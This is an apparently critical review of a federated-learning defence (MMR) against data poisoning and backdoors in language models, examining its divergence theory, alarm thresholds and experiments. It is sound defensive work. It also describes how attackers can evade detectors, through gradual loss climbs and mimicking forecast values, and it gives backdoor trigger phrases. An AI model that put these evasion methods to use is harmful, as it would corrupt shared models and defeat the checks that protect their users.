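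The trace also loses information about direction. Suppose honest deviations are equally large in 1,000 independent directions and the bias points along one of them. With 5% malicious clients and $\|b\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$, the variance in that direction becomes 48.5 times its honest value, while the trace rises by only 4.75%. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) describes a similar problem in molecular biology and brain imaging, where the combined variance of many variables can hide a real difference between two groups.

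Diakonikolas and Kane avoid it by searching for the direction with the largest variance. Corrupted points can move the average substantially only if many of them shift it in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. Their guarantees require more samples as the number of dimensions grows, but three subset models provide only three. To use this method, a server would have to work with individual updates, probably compressed.

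### When the signal shrinks or disappears

Behfar and Mortier say in their introduction that poisoning necessarily increases expected divergence. Their appendix corrects this. Poisoning raises the expected divergence only if

$$(1-p)\|b\|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma_m) - \text{tr}(\Sigma_h) > 0$$

They point out that coordinated malicious updates may vary less than honest ones, which partly offsets the effect of the bias. In the extreme case, malicious updates don't vary at all, so $\text{tr}(\Sigma_m)$ is zero. With $p = 0.05$ and $\|b\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$, the expected divergence would then be 0.25% below the honest baseline instead of 4.75% above it. The offset can't exceed $p$ times the baseline, or 5% here, so it matters most when the bias is small and already hard to detect. A bias with ten times the squared length would still raise divergence by 42.5%.

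The theorem also gives only an expected value. To judge whether a particular measurement is unusual, the server needs to know how much honest distances vary around their average. When both subsets have $n$ clients, Chen and Qin's variance formula puts the standard deviation of the squared distance at roughly $\sqrt{8\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_h^2)}/n$, again before the step size is applied. This shrinks at the same rate as the honest baseline as $n$ grows, so smaller subsets don't improve the ratio of average signal to noise either.

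If honest deviations are equally large in $d$ independent directions, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/d}$ of the baseline. It is 10% for 200 directions and 1% for 20,000, so a 4.75% increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation with 200 directions but obvious with 20,000. Behfar and Mortier don't report how the honest variation in their models is distributed, so we can't tell from the theorem whether an increase of this size would be detectable. A language model has millions of parameters, but its updates may vary mainly in far fewer directions.

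The formula assumes that the subsets are independent. MMR allows them to overlap, and the experiments with different ensemble sizes used an overlap ratio of 0.2. If two subsets share a fifth of their clients and those clients send both models the same update, the shared clients' contributions cancel. The expected squared distance is then a fifth smaller with or without poisoning, so the relative increase stays the same.

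The analysis also simplifies by assuming a fixed bias. Behfar and Mortier suggest that substituting an effective bias for $b$ could extend the analysis to other attacks, such as multiplying an update by a constant. But a malicious client that trains on corrupted data would tend to shift the model less once the model has learned those data. The client would then add less divergence in later rounds, even though the model remained contaminated.

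Behfar and Mortier extend the result to several rounds by assuming that the bias persists and that the server draws new clients independently each round. The total expected increase over $T$ rounds is then $T$ times the increase for one round. Honest drift adds up the same way, so the relative increase is still 4.75% after 20 rounds.

If the server kept the same subsets throughout, the attackers' pushes would build up in the same models, as in the earlier example of a slow attack. The average increase after 20 rounds would be 95% if honest deviations were independent from round to round. MMR gives up this advantage by rotating clients, though the advantage would be smaller in practice because honest clients whose data differ permanently would also keep pushing their model in the same direction.

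Both calculations ignore how differences between models affect later training. MMR's models are identical only before the first round. From the second round on, clients receive models that already differ, so no single average honest update $g$ cancels from the comparison. When Kwok and colleagues made small changes to one of two identical image classifiers, the distance between the copies didn't show the exponential growth that a simple linear model of training would predict, and changes of different sizes led to almost indistinguishable curves. In a system that behaved this way, the distance between two models late in training would be a poor measure of the size of the change that first separated them. MMR's pre-trained models may behave differently.

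## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Honest models always differ a little, so the server needs a rule for how much divergence is too much. Behfar and Mortier give MMR two such rules. The distance rule calculates the mean and standard deviation of all pairwise distances between models in the current round, then flags any distance that exceeds the mean by more than some multiple of the standard deviation. The loss rule compares each model's probe-set loss with a moving average of that model's earlier losses, and flags a sudden increase that is large relative to the loss's usual variation.

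Someone still has to choose the multiple used in each threshold, although Behfar and Mortier describe these thresholds as adaptive and free of fixed settings. The paper doesn't give the multiple for either rule. With three models, the number used in the main tests, this choice almost entirely determines how the distance rule behaves.

### Why three distances are too few

Suppose models A and C are close together and B is equally far from both. Two of the three distances are then large. They raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so each is only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, however far B has moved.

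The same thing happens with more models, though less severely. If a share $f$ of the distances are high by the same amount $h$ and the rest are equal, the mean rises by $fh$ and the standard deviation is $h\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Each high distance is therefore $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard deviations above the mean, regardless of $h$. When one of $N$ models deviates, it is in a share $2/N$ of the pairs, so each of its distances is $\sqrt{(N-2)/2}$ standard deviations above the mean.

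The server could instead give each model one score, its mean distance to the others. A lone deviating model then has the one high score among $N$, so $f$ is $1/N$ and the result is $\sqrt{N-1}$.

| Models | Pairs | Deviating model's distances, in standard deviations above the mean | Deviating model's score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
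| 10 | 45 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 190 | 3.00 | 4.36 |

The last column is a hard limit. Samuelson's inequality shows that no value in a set of $n$ can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the set's mean. A rule that flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean can therefore never raise an alarm with ten models or fewer. These limits assume that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n$. Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead, which lowers the limit for ten models from 3 to 2.85.

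MMR's distance rule also has a problem with three models, because the largest of three unequal distances is always between 0.71 and 1.41 standard deviations above their mean. If the threshold is below 0.71 standard deviations, the rule raises an alarm at every check, and if it is above 1.41, the rule never does. A single bad model produces a value at the very bottom of this range, so almost any honest round looks more suspicious by this measure.

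In the example with nine clients, the distances were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the largest is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. If three honest models had distances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the largest would be 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. A server that set its threshold at one standard deviation above the mean would therefore raise an alarm about the honest models and miss the attack.

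The distance rule also misses any change that affects all distances equally. If every distance doubles, so do the mean and standard deviation, and each distance stays on the same side of the threshold. The rule therefore cannot detect the rise in average distance that Theorem 1 predicts. To detect it, the server has to compare the current round with earlier ones.

One possible fix is to leave the suspect model out when calculating the mean and standard deviation. This works reasonably well with ten models, but with three, removing B leaves only the distance between A and C, and one distance isn't enough to estimate a standard deviation.

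### The three-sigma rule

In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) apply the same kind of rule to individual clients in federated learning. They score each client by the distance between its model and the previous round's global model. The server removes every client whose score exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. They call this the three-sigma rule because 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

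Their default is 10 clients and they divide by $n-1$, so no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and a literal three-sigma rule would never remove anyone. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3 with four malicious clients in ten, and 0.5 worked best. A low value was necessary because, by the formula above, four equally extreme scores among ten are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so any $\lambda$ above that would miss all four.

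A $\lambda$ of 0.5 is safe for honest clients only while attackers raise the mean score. If all ten clients are honest and their scores are normally distributed, about 31% of scores exceed the threshold, so the server would remove about three clients.

To limit this, the system first checks whether each client's model points in a similar direction to the last global model and to that client's own previous model. It moves to the removal stage only if the similarity is low. With the best setting, this check correctly identified whether a round was attacked at least 93% of the time. Test accuracy was about the same with no attackers as with 20% or 40% attackers, though accuracy can stay high even when the server discards some honest work.

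The measure used to choose $\lambda$ doesn't capture this drawback. It divides the number of attackers caught by the sum of attackers caught, false positives and total attackers. In a round without attackers, the numerator is zero, so the score is zero whether one honest client is removed or five.

In the version published in 2026, Han, Wu and colleagues named the system CustodianFL and added a bound on the chance of removing an honest client:

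$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

This bound is about 0.15% for $\lambda = 3$ but 70% for their default of 0.5. For a label-flipping attack with one malicious client in ten, they raised $\lambda$ to 2, where the bound is 2.7%. Raising $\lambda$ raises the threshold and makes subtle attacks easier to miss, although they describe the change as a tighter boundary for a subtle attack.

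The bound assumes that honest scores are normally distributed. Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes this a reasonable approximation, especially with 30 or more clients. But that theorem applies to sums and averages of many values, so adding clients gives a better picture of the scores' distribution without making it more normal. Their stronger argument is that each score combines thousands of parameters, which can smooth out irregularities. This still requires the clients to have similar typical scores, which they may not have if their data are heterogeneous.

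The guarantee is much weaker if the values are not normally distributed. For any distribution with a finite variance, up to 11% of values can lie three or more standard deviations from the mean. The bound also requires the mean and standard deviation of honest clients, but the server calculates both from all clients, including attackers.

### Medians

A server can reduce the attackers' influence on the threshold by using the median instead of the mean. It can then measure spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. For normally distributed values, one standard deviation is about 1.5 MADs. Behfar and Mortier use this rule in one of the defences they compare with MMR, to measure how far the longest client update is from the median length.

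One extreme value barely moves the median or the MAD, so there is no limit on how many MADs it can be from the median. In the nine-client example, the models' scores were 0.55, 0.95 and 0.50. The median is 0.55 and the MAD is 0.05, so model B, which scored 0.95, is eight MADs above the median.

A score eight MADs above the median is not decisive when there are only three scores. The MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighboring scores, and two of three honest scores often land close together by chance. If the scores were three independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would be at least eight MADs above the median about 10% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would take a threshold of about 82 MADs.

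With ten or twenty models, the MAD is much steadier, and the rule works if well over half of the models are clean. When contaminated models are in the majority, they set the median and the clean models become the outliers. The rule also fails if more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero and any difference from the median looks infinitely large relative to it.

### Learning the normal range from earlier rounds

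Three models contain very little information about normal variation, so the server has to get it from elsewhere, most naturally from earlier training. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different arrangement, in which each machine holds a few layers of a language model and passes its results to the next. Trusted verifier computers between the machines compare each result with a moving average of earlier results.

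Their threshold uses the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of recent distances that passed the test. A verifier flags a machine if its distance is more than $k$ IQRs from the median. The value of $k$ starts at 1.5, and the system adjusts it to keep the false alarm rate below a target such as 1%.

This adjustment is necessary because Sentinel measures from the median. The traditional rule measures 1.5 IQRs outwards from the quartiles and flags 0.7% of normally distributed values. Measuring the same distance from the median brings the limits closer together and flags 4.3%. A $k$ of about 1.9 would reduce that to 1%.

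Sentinel has plenty of data for estimating quartiles. In the main experiments, eight machines worked on each group of layers and the system kept distances from the last 100 steps, for a total of up to 800. An MMR server with three models and one score per model would need 267 checks to collect 800 scores.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested the system without its moving average of earlier results, comparing each result only with the average of the current step. The share of flagged machines that were malicious fell from 100% to 23%. This suggests that comparisons within a single step can be unreliable, although the test changed only the reference point for the distances and the system isn't federated learning.

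The history has to start with only honest machines, so Sentinel runs without attackers for its first 1,000 steps, a fifth of the training run in most experiments. Starting detection earlier caught most attackers but also flagged many honest machines, because training was still changing quickly.

An open federated system may never have a period when every client is trustworthy. If an attacker is active from the start, the server learns a normal range that includes the attack. The traffic sensors in Cretu and colleagues' experiments learned to classify attack packets as normal in the same way.

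The number of clean checks also limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. Suppose the server sets its threshold at the highest divergence from $n$ clean checks. If conditions don't change, the next honest check is equally likely to rank anywhere among all $n+1$, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is $1/(n+1)$. That is 4.8% after 20 clean checks and 1% after 99.

The total distance between models grows during training even when every contributor is honest, so a threshold set in early rounds may eventually flag everyone. Measuring the distance between the models' latest updates instead helps, as does setting the threshold from recent checks only.

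But an attacker can evade a moving window, including the one in MMR's loss rule, by raising the loss slowly. Suppose the server compares the current loss with the average of the previous ten rounds, and an attacker raises the loss by 0.01 every round. The current loss is always 0.055 above the average, even after 100 rounds have raised it by 1.0 in total. Measuring the jump in standard deviations doesn't help, because the steady climb increases the standard deviation too. Without other noise, the current loss is always 1.92 standard deviations above the average, whatever the size of the steps, so a two-standard-deviation rule would never be triggered.

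Sentinel's threshold also worked less well outside its main setting. When more than 60% of the malicious machines attacked at once, false positives rose significantly. With a larger, 1.2-billion-parameter model and little retuning, Sentinel caught every machine that sent out-of-date results, but only 37.5% of the machines it flagged were malicious.

### Re-drawing the subsets

A server that can read individual updates can also estimate ordinary variation by shuffling the clients into new subsets, averaging each subset's updates and measuring the distances again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much subsets of a given size tend to differ by chance, without assuming a normal distribution.

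A threshold set by shuffling the current round's updates can't reveal an attacker. In the nine-client example, whichever subset client 5 joins will have an average about 1 above the others, so nearly every shuffle produces a divergence like the real one. More generally, the server drew the original subsets at random, so they are one more shuffle of the same updates. If the server sets the threshold at a level that 1% of shuffles exceed, the real comparison will exceed it 1% of the time, with or without an attack.

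The server therefore has to shuffle updates that are presumed clean, such as those from trusted clients or earlier rounds. Sixty clean updates can provide a huge number of simulated comparisons, but they can't show how other clients behave.

All the updates must also start from the same model. MMR's models differ after the first round, so an update to model A doesn't reliably show what the same client would have sent for model B. Shuffling also simulates only one round. To learn how far honest models drift over 20 rounds, the server would have to repeat the full training each time it drew new subsets.

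### Repeated checks

A low false-alarm rate for one check can become a high one over a whole training run. Behfar and Mortier ran most tests for 20 rounds with three models, which would make 60 checks if the server tested each model once per round. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

If the server tests distance and loss separately, it makes 120 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 70%. The real figures would be somewhat lower because false alarms cluster: the models' distances overlap, and a model that has drifted tends to remain far from the others.

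Keeping the chance of any false alarm over 60 checks at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of only about 0.08% per check. For normally distributed scores, that means raising the threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. To set the threshold from past data instead, the server would need about 1,200 clean checks.

Alternatively, the server can wait for several alarms before it acts. Sentinel bans a machine after five violations and subtracts one from the count after 100 clean steps in a row, but it bans the machine immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold. This protects honest machines only if false alarms are rare enough. With independent errors and a false alarm rate of 1% per step, an honest machine would collect five violations after about 900 steps on average, well before the end of a 5,000-step run. At 0.1%, it would almost never be banned. Dolatabadi and colleagues report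 a perfect score in their run without attackers, so the real rate was probably well below 1%.

Counting alarms per model works less well for MMR because MMR rotates clients between models, so an attacker may not stay with one long enough for a count to build up.

### False alarms against missed attacks

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the server already knows their mean and standard deviation from clean rounds. One attack raises a model's score by two standard deviations and another by four.

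| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per check | Chance of a false alarm in 60 checks | Weaker attack missed | Stronger attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | nearly 100% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 75% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8% | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 98% | 50% |

No threshold handles the weaker attack well. Lowering both error rates at once requires making the attack stand out more or reducing honest variation, for example with a better measure of divergence.

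How reliably a threshold detects the 4.75% increase calculated earlier from Theorem 1 depends heavily on how much honest distances vary. If attacks raised the distance by exactly that amount at every check, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 99% of them when the standard deviation of honest distances is 1% of the baseline, but only 3% when the standard deviation is 10%.

An attacker who keeps going gives the server more chances to detect the attack. Over 60 independent checks, a 3% detection rate becomes an 86% chance of at least one alarm. But an honest ensemble would also have a 45% chance of at least one, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. If the server waits for three alarms, the chance of a false positive drops to about 2%, but the chance of catching the attack drops to 30%.

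The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only triggers a closer inspection, as in the first stage of CustodianFL, the server can set a low threshold and tolerate frequent false alarms. If it restores an old checkpoint, every false alarm discards honest training. Excluding clients requires even more caution, because the rarer attackers are, the larger the share of flagged clients who are honest. The same trade-off applies to the threshold FedGT uses to decide which clients to blame.

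## How well has the signal detected poisoning in experiments?

So far, only Behfar and Mortier appear to have tested MMR directly, using simulations. In the main tests, 100 clients trained three small language models for 20 rounds, and each client had a 20%, 50% or 100% chance of being available in each round. The server used no defence, MMR, or a detector based on either the history or the length of updates.

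The clients trained on short text prompts. Each honest client received a random selection from a hand-made pool of sentence openings, and the paper lists ten, including "Once upon a time," and "To bake a cake, first,". In the backdoor attack, malicious clients received the same prompts plus trigger phrases such as "Press the red button to". The other two attacks were the scaled-gradient attack, in which malicious clients multiplied their updates by a fixed factor, and the slow-drift attack, in which they added a small, constant bias in every round.

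In Behfar and Mortier's simulation, honest clients differ only in which prompts they drew from one small pool, and under the backdoor attack only malicious clients have text from outside it. A detector that reacted to any unfamiliar text would therefore score as well as one that reacted to poisoning. Behfar and Mortier argue that realistic text isn't necessary because the detectors respond only to the geometry of the updates, but MMR also uses losses on a probe set, and the geometry depends on the data.

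It's also unclear how much harm the attacks did. Behfar and Mortier don't report how often a trigger changed the finished models' output. They don't report how good the models were on ordinary text either, although keeping the models useful was one of their goals for the evaluation.

### Detection scores

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attacked case gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attacked cases score 5 and 2, and three clean cases score 1, 3 and 4. The attacked case has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

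For backdoor attacks, MMR had the highest AUC of the methods tested:

| Participation | MMR | History-based detector | Update-length detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 to 0.9 | Falls to about 0.55 | Rises to 0.65 to 0.7 |
| 50% | Settles at 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.6 | Settles at 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 100% | About 0.9 | Below MMR | Below MMR |

A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still have a poor detection rate at any threshold a server would want to use. If scores are normally distributed and equally spread in clean and attacked cases, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches 57% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 30% at a 1% rate. With an AUC of 0.75, it catches 24% and 8.5%, respectively.

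The paper also doesn't define a "case", which could be a round, a model or a client. Some rounds contain no attacker, and the AUC depends on whether those rounds count as attacked or clean.

In a separate comparison of the three attacks, MMR's AUC for backdoors was only 0.65 to 0.7. The share of malicious clients may have differed, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

Scaled gradients were easy to detect at first, with an AUC of around 0.8, but the AUC later fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) describes a similar decline in ordinary federated learning. A client with all its labels flipped stood out clearly in the second round but less so later, because all the clients kept receiving the same averaged model and their own models grew more alike. MMR moves clients between models, which could spread an attack through the ensemble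 and make its models more alike too.

For slow drift, the AUC was between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. At 0.3, the clean case has the higher score in 70% of pairs of one clean and one poisoned case. Behfar and Mortier attribute this to the attack's subtlety, but even an attack that left no trace would give an AUC of about 0.5. The low values could be noise from a small number of runs, or the attack may have made the models look more normal. Reversing the scores would turn 0.3 into 0.7, but it would also turn the 0.9 for backdoors into 0.1, so it would help only if the server's operator knew in advance which attack to expect.

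### Does adding models help?

In the tests of different ensemble sizes described earlier, all at 20% participation, Behfar and Mortier ran each combination of attack and ensemble size with three random seeds. These are the reported divergences for ensembles of two or more models:

| Attack | Two models | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 0.60, a spike in round 1 | 99.47 and 82.52; two models quarantined in one run | 2.94 to 4.26; divergence events in two runs |
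| Scaled gradient | 5.90 to 20.7, spikes in round 2 | 0.038, too weak for an alarm | 3.82 in one run; no anomalies in the others |
| Backdoor | 3.35 to 4.84; repeated alerts, no isolation | 0.35 to 0.59; minor spikes, no isolation | 16.53 to 16.85 in one run; no divergence in the others |

The numbers don't rise from left to right for any of the three attacks, as they should if more models made attacks easier to see. For scaled gradients and backdoors, the signal was weaker with three models than with two. The results list a quarantine in only one of the 27 runs with more than one model. That run was under slow drift, the attack with the lowest AUC.

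Even that run is hard to interpret, because the server quarantined two of its three models and the paper doesn't report whether both were contaminated. If only one was, the server also removed a clean model.

As noted earlier, the paper's divergence formula can't produce values above 4, but five of the nine entries in the table include them. The table also has no runs without attackers, so readers can't tell how often honest training produces a value as high as 99.

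Adding models may also have reduced the number of clients assigned to each. About 20 clients were available in each round. If the server divided them among the models, each model would have had about ten clients in an ensemble of two but only about four in an ensemble of five, plus some shared with other models. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more models from the effect of fewer clients per model.

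The server also recorded the variance of the models' probe losses, which didn't follow the parameter divergence. With five models under slow drift, the divergence was around 3 or 4, but the loss variance was at most 0.0006, so the models performed almost identically on the probe set. With two models under the backdoor attack, the variance was about 1.0, so the two losses were one to two units apart, depending on how the variance was calculated. This is surprising because a stealthy backdoor should barely change the loss on ordinary prompts. Either this backdoor wasn't stealthy, or something other than the attack separated the models.

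### Fast alarms and false alarms

Behfar and Mortier report that MMR's time to detect backdoors stayed close to zero rounds at every level of participation, while the history-based detector took one to three rounds at 20% participation.

A short detection time is only impressive if false alarms are rare, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that raised an alarm at random in half of all rounds would wait only one round, on average, before its first alarm. One that raised an alarm at every check would have a detection time of zero. As shown earlier, MMR's distance rule does raise an alarm at every check if there are three models and the threshold is low enough.

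The paper also doesn't define detection time clearly. It reports the longest detection times for the server with no defence, even though that server has no detector. If detection time is counted from the first round, some of MMR's fast alarms may have come before any malicious client had taken part.

Some other defences do have published error rates. *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026) reports that BaFFLe, which asks clients to test each new global model on their own data, detected 100% of attacks on two image datasets, with fewer than 5% false positives. Those tests used different data and attacks from MMR's, so the figures can't be used to rank the two, but they give a server operator a rough idea of the errors to expect from BaFFLe.

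Behfar and Mortier also don't report how often MMR blamed the right clients. Their reported experiments vary participation, the share of attackers and the type of attack, but not how much honest clients' data differ, even though the abstract mentions tests under "varying heterogeneity".

### Was Flanders a fair opponent?

The history-based detector carries the name of Flanders, a system introduced by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. It rests on the idea that honest training is more predictable than an attack. The server puts the clients' models from one round side by side in a matrix $\Theta_{t-1}$, with one column per client and one row per parameter, and uses it to forecast the next round's matrix:

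$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B$$

The matrix $A$ combines information across parameters, and $B$ combines it across clients. The server estimates both from recent rounds. It then scores each client by the squared distance between its actual model and the forecast, and averages only the models with the lowest scores.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested the Flanders detector on image classifiers trained by 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. When 20% of the clients were malicious, Flanders flagged all of the malicious clients and no others under three of the four attacks. Under the fourth attack, on two of the datasets, only 13% of the clients it flagged were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

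These results depended on information that a real server wouldn't have. Gabrielli and colleagues present Flanders as a method that doesn't require the number of attackers, but in their experiments the server removed exactly as many clients as were malicious. Under this rule, the server would remove no one in a run without attackers, so the tests don't provide a false-alarm rate.

Behfar and Mortier used a much simpler detector. It compresses each update to 128 numbers, measures how far the most extreme recent update is from a robust centre, and raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a smoothed average of past values by a fixed factor. The score described in the paper doesn't use a forecast, although forecasting is the central idea of Flanders. They also expand the Flanders abbreviation MAR as "Model-Activation Representation", but it originally stood for the matrix autoregressive model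 in the equation above.

The choice of attack also put Flanders at a disadvantage. Gabrielli and colleagues designed it for attacks that damage a model's overall performance, often with most clients malicious, and they distinguish these from backdoors. They also recommend it for groups of tens to hundreds of clients, where the server is more likely to select the same client in consecutive rounds. MMR's higher AUC in this comparison is therefore evidence that it beat a simplified version of Flanders on a task Flanders wasn't designed for.

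The update-length detector can miss a backdoor client that trains normally on altered text, because nothing about that attack requires a long update.

### Can a server learn enough about each client?

Behfar and Mortier give a theoretical reason to expect history-based detectors to fail when clients participate irregularly. In their Theorem 2, a server tests one client at a time for a consistent bias $b$ by measuring how far each of the client's updates points in the direction of $b$. These measurements have standard deviation $\sigma$, and their average is higher by $\|b\|$ for a malicious client.

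Averaging $K$ observations reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, so the bias becomes easier to see as $K$ grows. The server needs

$$K \geq \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of flagging an honest client and $1-\beta$ is the chance of flagging a malicious one. The $z$ terms are the corresponding points on a standard normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If the noise is as large as the bias, the server needs $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \approx 7.8$ observations, rounded up to eight.

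At 20% participation, a client takes 40 rounds on average to provide eight observations. Because participation varies between clients, about 56% would have provided eight by then. Only about 3% would have done so within the 20 rounds used in the experiments.

A significance level of 5% is also lenient when the server tests every client. With 95 honest clients and five malicious ones, the server would flag about five honest clients and four malicious ones. Lowering the level to 0.1% would prevent most of these false accusations but require 18 observations, which would take 90 rounds on average.

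The theorem doesn't rule out history-based detection, because stronger attacks take fewer observations to detect. If the bias is three times the noise, one observation is enough. Only the noise in the direction of $b$ matters. In the earlier example where honest variation was spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the noise in each direction was about 3% of the bias, so a server that knew which direction to check could detect the bias from one update. Real servers usually don't know the direction, which makes their task harder than the one in the theorem.

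Flanders also differs from the detector in Theorem 2 because it requires the client's participation only in the previous round. If the client was absent from that round, Flanders instead uses the distance between the client's model and the current global model. At 20% participation, it would do this about four times out of five. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that Flanders then becomes similar to older methods that compare clients within one round. It loses the benefit of its forecasts but can still catch obvious outliers.

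A small test used ten clients, two of them malicious. The trained model's accuracy was 75% when a fifth of the clients took part in each round, 83% with half and 92% with all of them. Lower participation may have weakened the detector, but it also meant less training data per round. The test didn't include an undefended model, which could have separated the two effects.

MMR's own experiments are a better test of the theorem. If the history-based detector did poorly because it had too few observations, it should have done much better at 50% participation, where about 87% of clients would appear at least eight times in 20 rounds. But its AUC barely changed, going from about 0.55 to between 0.55 and 0.6, so the detector's design or the choice of attack is a more likely explanation.

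Comparing models over time can work even when clients miss rounds. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studied a different threat, in which a malicious server sends manipulated models to its clients. Each client compares the model it receives with its own last version, which may be several rounds old, so honest training can produce a large difference. With 100 clients and 30% participation, the detector still reached an AUC of 0.999 in one test. But the victims always took part in the attacked rounds, and the manipulated models may have been much more unusual than a subtle poisoned update.

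### What a model alarm leaves unsettled

MMR can raise an alarm without having seen the malicious client before, but it largely loses this advantage when the task is to identify that client. If an alarm flags a model with seven clients, any of the seven could be responsible. Using alarms alone, the server can narrow the list only after those clients have taken part in other subsets, by checking which of them keep appearing in abnormal models.

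This can take much longer than studying the clients directly. When the server averages $n$ updates, one client's bias shrinks to $\|b\|/n$, but the noise shrinks only to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, the server therefore needs $n$ times as many observations. With seven clients per subset and noise equal to the bias, it would need to observe the same client about 55 times instead of eight, which would take about 275 rounds at 20% participation. A server that can read individual updates, as MMR's can, would do better to use them for this step, but it would then have the same shortage of observations as other history-based detectors.

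MMR's algorithm appears to allow for this. It first creates an empty record of each client's reputation and history, although Behfar and Mortier write in their conclusion that MMR avoids keeping such histories. The outlier detector in *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* likewise flags a client only after its divergence has been high in at least four repetitions.

### The cost of running several models

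Behfar and Mortier report that MMR took less time per round and used less memory than every alternative, including no defence. However, they tested a simplified version of Flanders that doesn't do the same calculations as the original, so its running time can't be used to estimate the original's. An advantage over the original is still plausible, because the original has to estimate large matrices, and Gabrielli and colleagues name the amount of computation it needs as a limitation.

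The comparison with no defence, in which MMR used less memory, is harder to believe. An undefended server trains one model, while MMR trains three, compares them and runs each on a probe set. A model with 80 million parameters takes up about 320 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so two more copies should add about 640 megabytes. The server could keep some copies on disk, but that would take time and still wouldn't bring memory use below that of a server with one model.

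One possible explanation is that the runs involved different amounts of client training. All the simulated clients shared one workstation, so a run with fewer active clients would finish its rounds sooner. The memory measurements may also have covered different processes, or the programs may have loaded their models in different ways. Behfar and Mortier don't explain the result, and they list the overhead of maintaining several models as a limitation in their conclusion.

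If each of the three models has as many clients as a single model would, total client training triples. If the server instead divides the same clients among the three models, each model learns from about a third as much data per round. The experiments don't measure the extra client training or the possible loss in model quality.

### Untested attackers and replication

None of the reported attacks tried to avoid MMR's detector, which can matter a lot, as tests of Flanders show. Gabrielli and colleagues gave attackers the same forecasting model as the server and told them which parameters the server would check. The attackers submitted the forecast values as their parameters. On one image dataset, the trained model's accuracy was 25% with plain averaging and 10% with Flanders, probably because Flanders kept the poisoned models and discarded honest ones. When the attackers had to guess which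 parameters the server would check, accuracy with Flanders was about the same as with plain averaging.

An attacker could try something similar against MMR by training its own copies of the models and keeping its updates within the usual range of divergence. The attack might not work as well because the attacker would have to guess the other clients' updates and which subset it would join, but no one appears to have tested it.

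As of October 2026, no revised version or independent replication of the June paper appears to be public. Behfar and Mortier link to an anonymised repository that they say contains the full implementation and the settings for every experiment. Another group could use the code to find out which quantity reached 99.47, what the thresholds were and how the overhead was measured. Repeating the experiments without malicious clients would also provide the missing false-alarm rate.

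## How is a divergent model traced to the responsible clients?

Suppose an alarm flags a model trained by 20 clients, and 5% of all clients are malicious. Subsets of this size contain one attacker on average, but only 64% contain at least one, and those that do average about 1.6 attackers and 18.4 honest clients. A server that expelled the whole subset would therefore remove about 12 honest clients for every attacker.

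Behfar and Mortier propose narrowing the list by checking where client assignments overlap. In their algorithm, a function called IdentifyClients does this. It receives the updates, models, assignments and alarms, but they don't describe how it combines them.

### Elimination by regrouping

One simple way to use the overlaps is to draw new subsets every round and keep suspecting only the clients that were in a flagged subset every time. Suppose there is one attacker among 100 clients, the server splits them at random into three equal subsets each round, and its test for contamination is always right. An honest client then has about a one-in-three chance of landing in the attacker's subset. After $R$ rounds, the expected number of honest clients still under suspicion is

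$$\frac{99}{3^R}$$

With random assignments, an average of 33 honest clients remain on the list after one round, 1.2 after four and 0.4 after five. The chance that at least one remains after five rounds is about one in three. Planned assignments do better because five rounds allow $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences of subsets. The server can therefore give each of the 100 clients a different sequence, and the pattern of alarms then matches only the attacker's.

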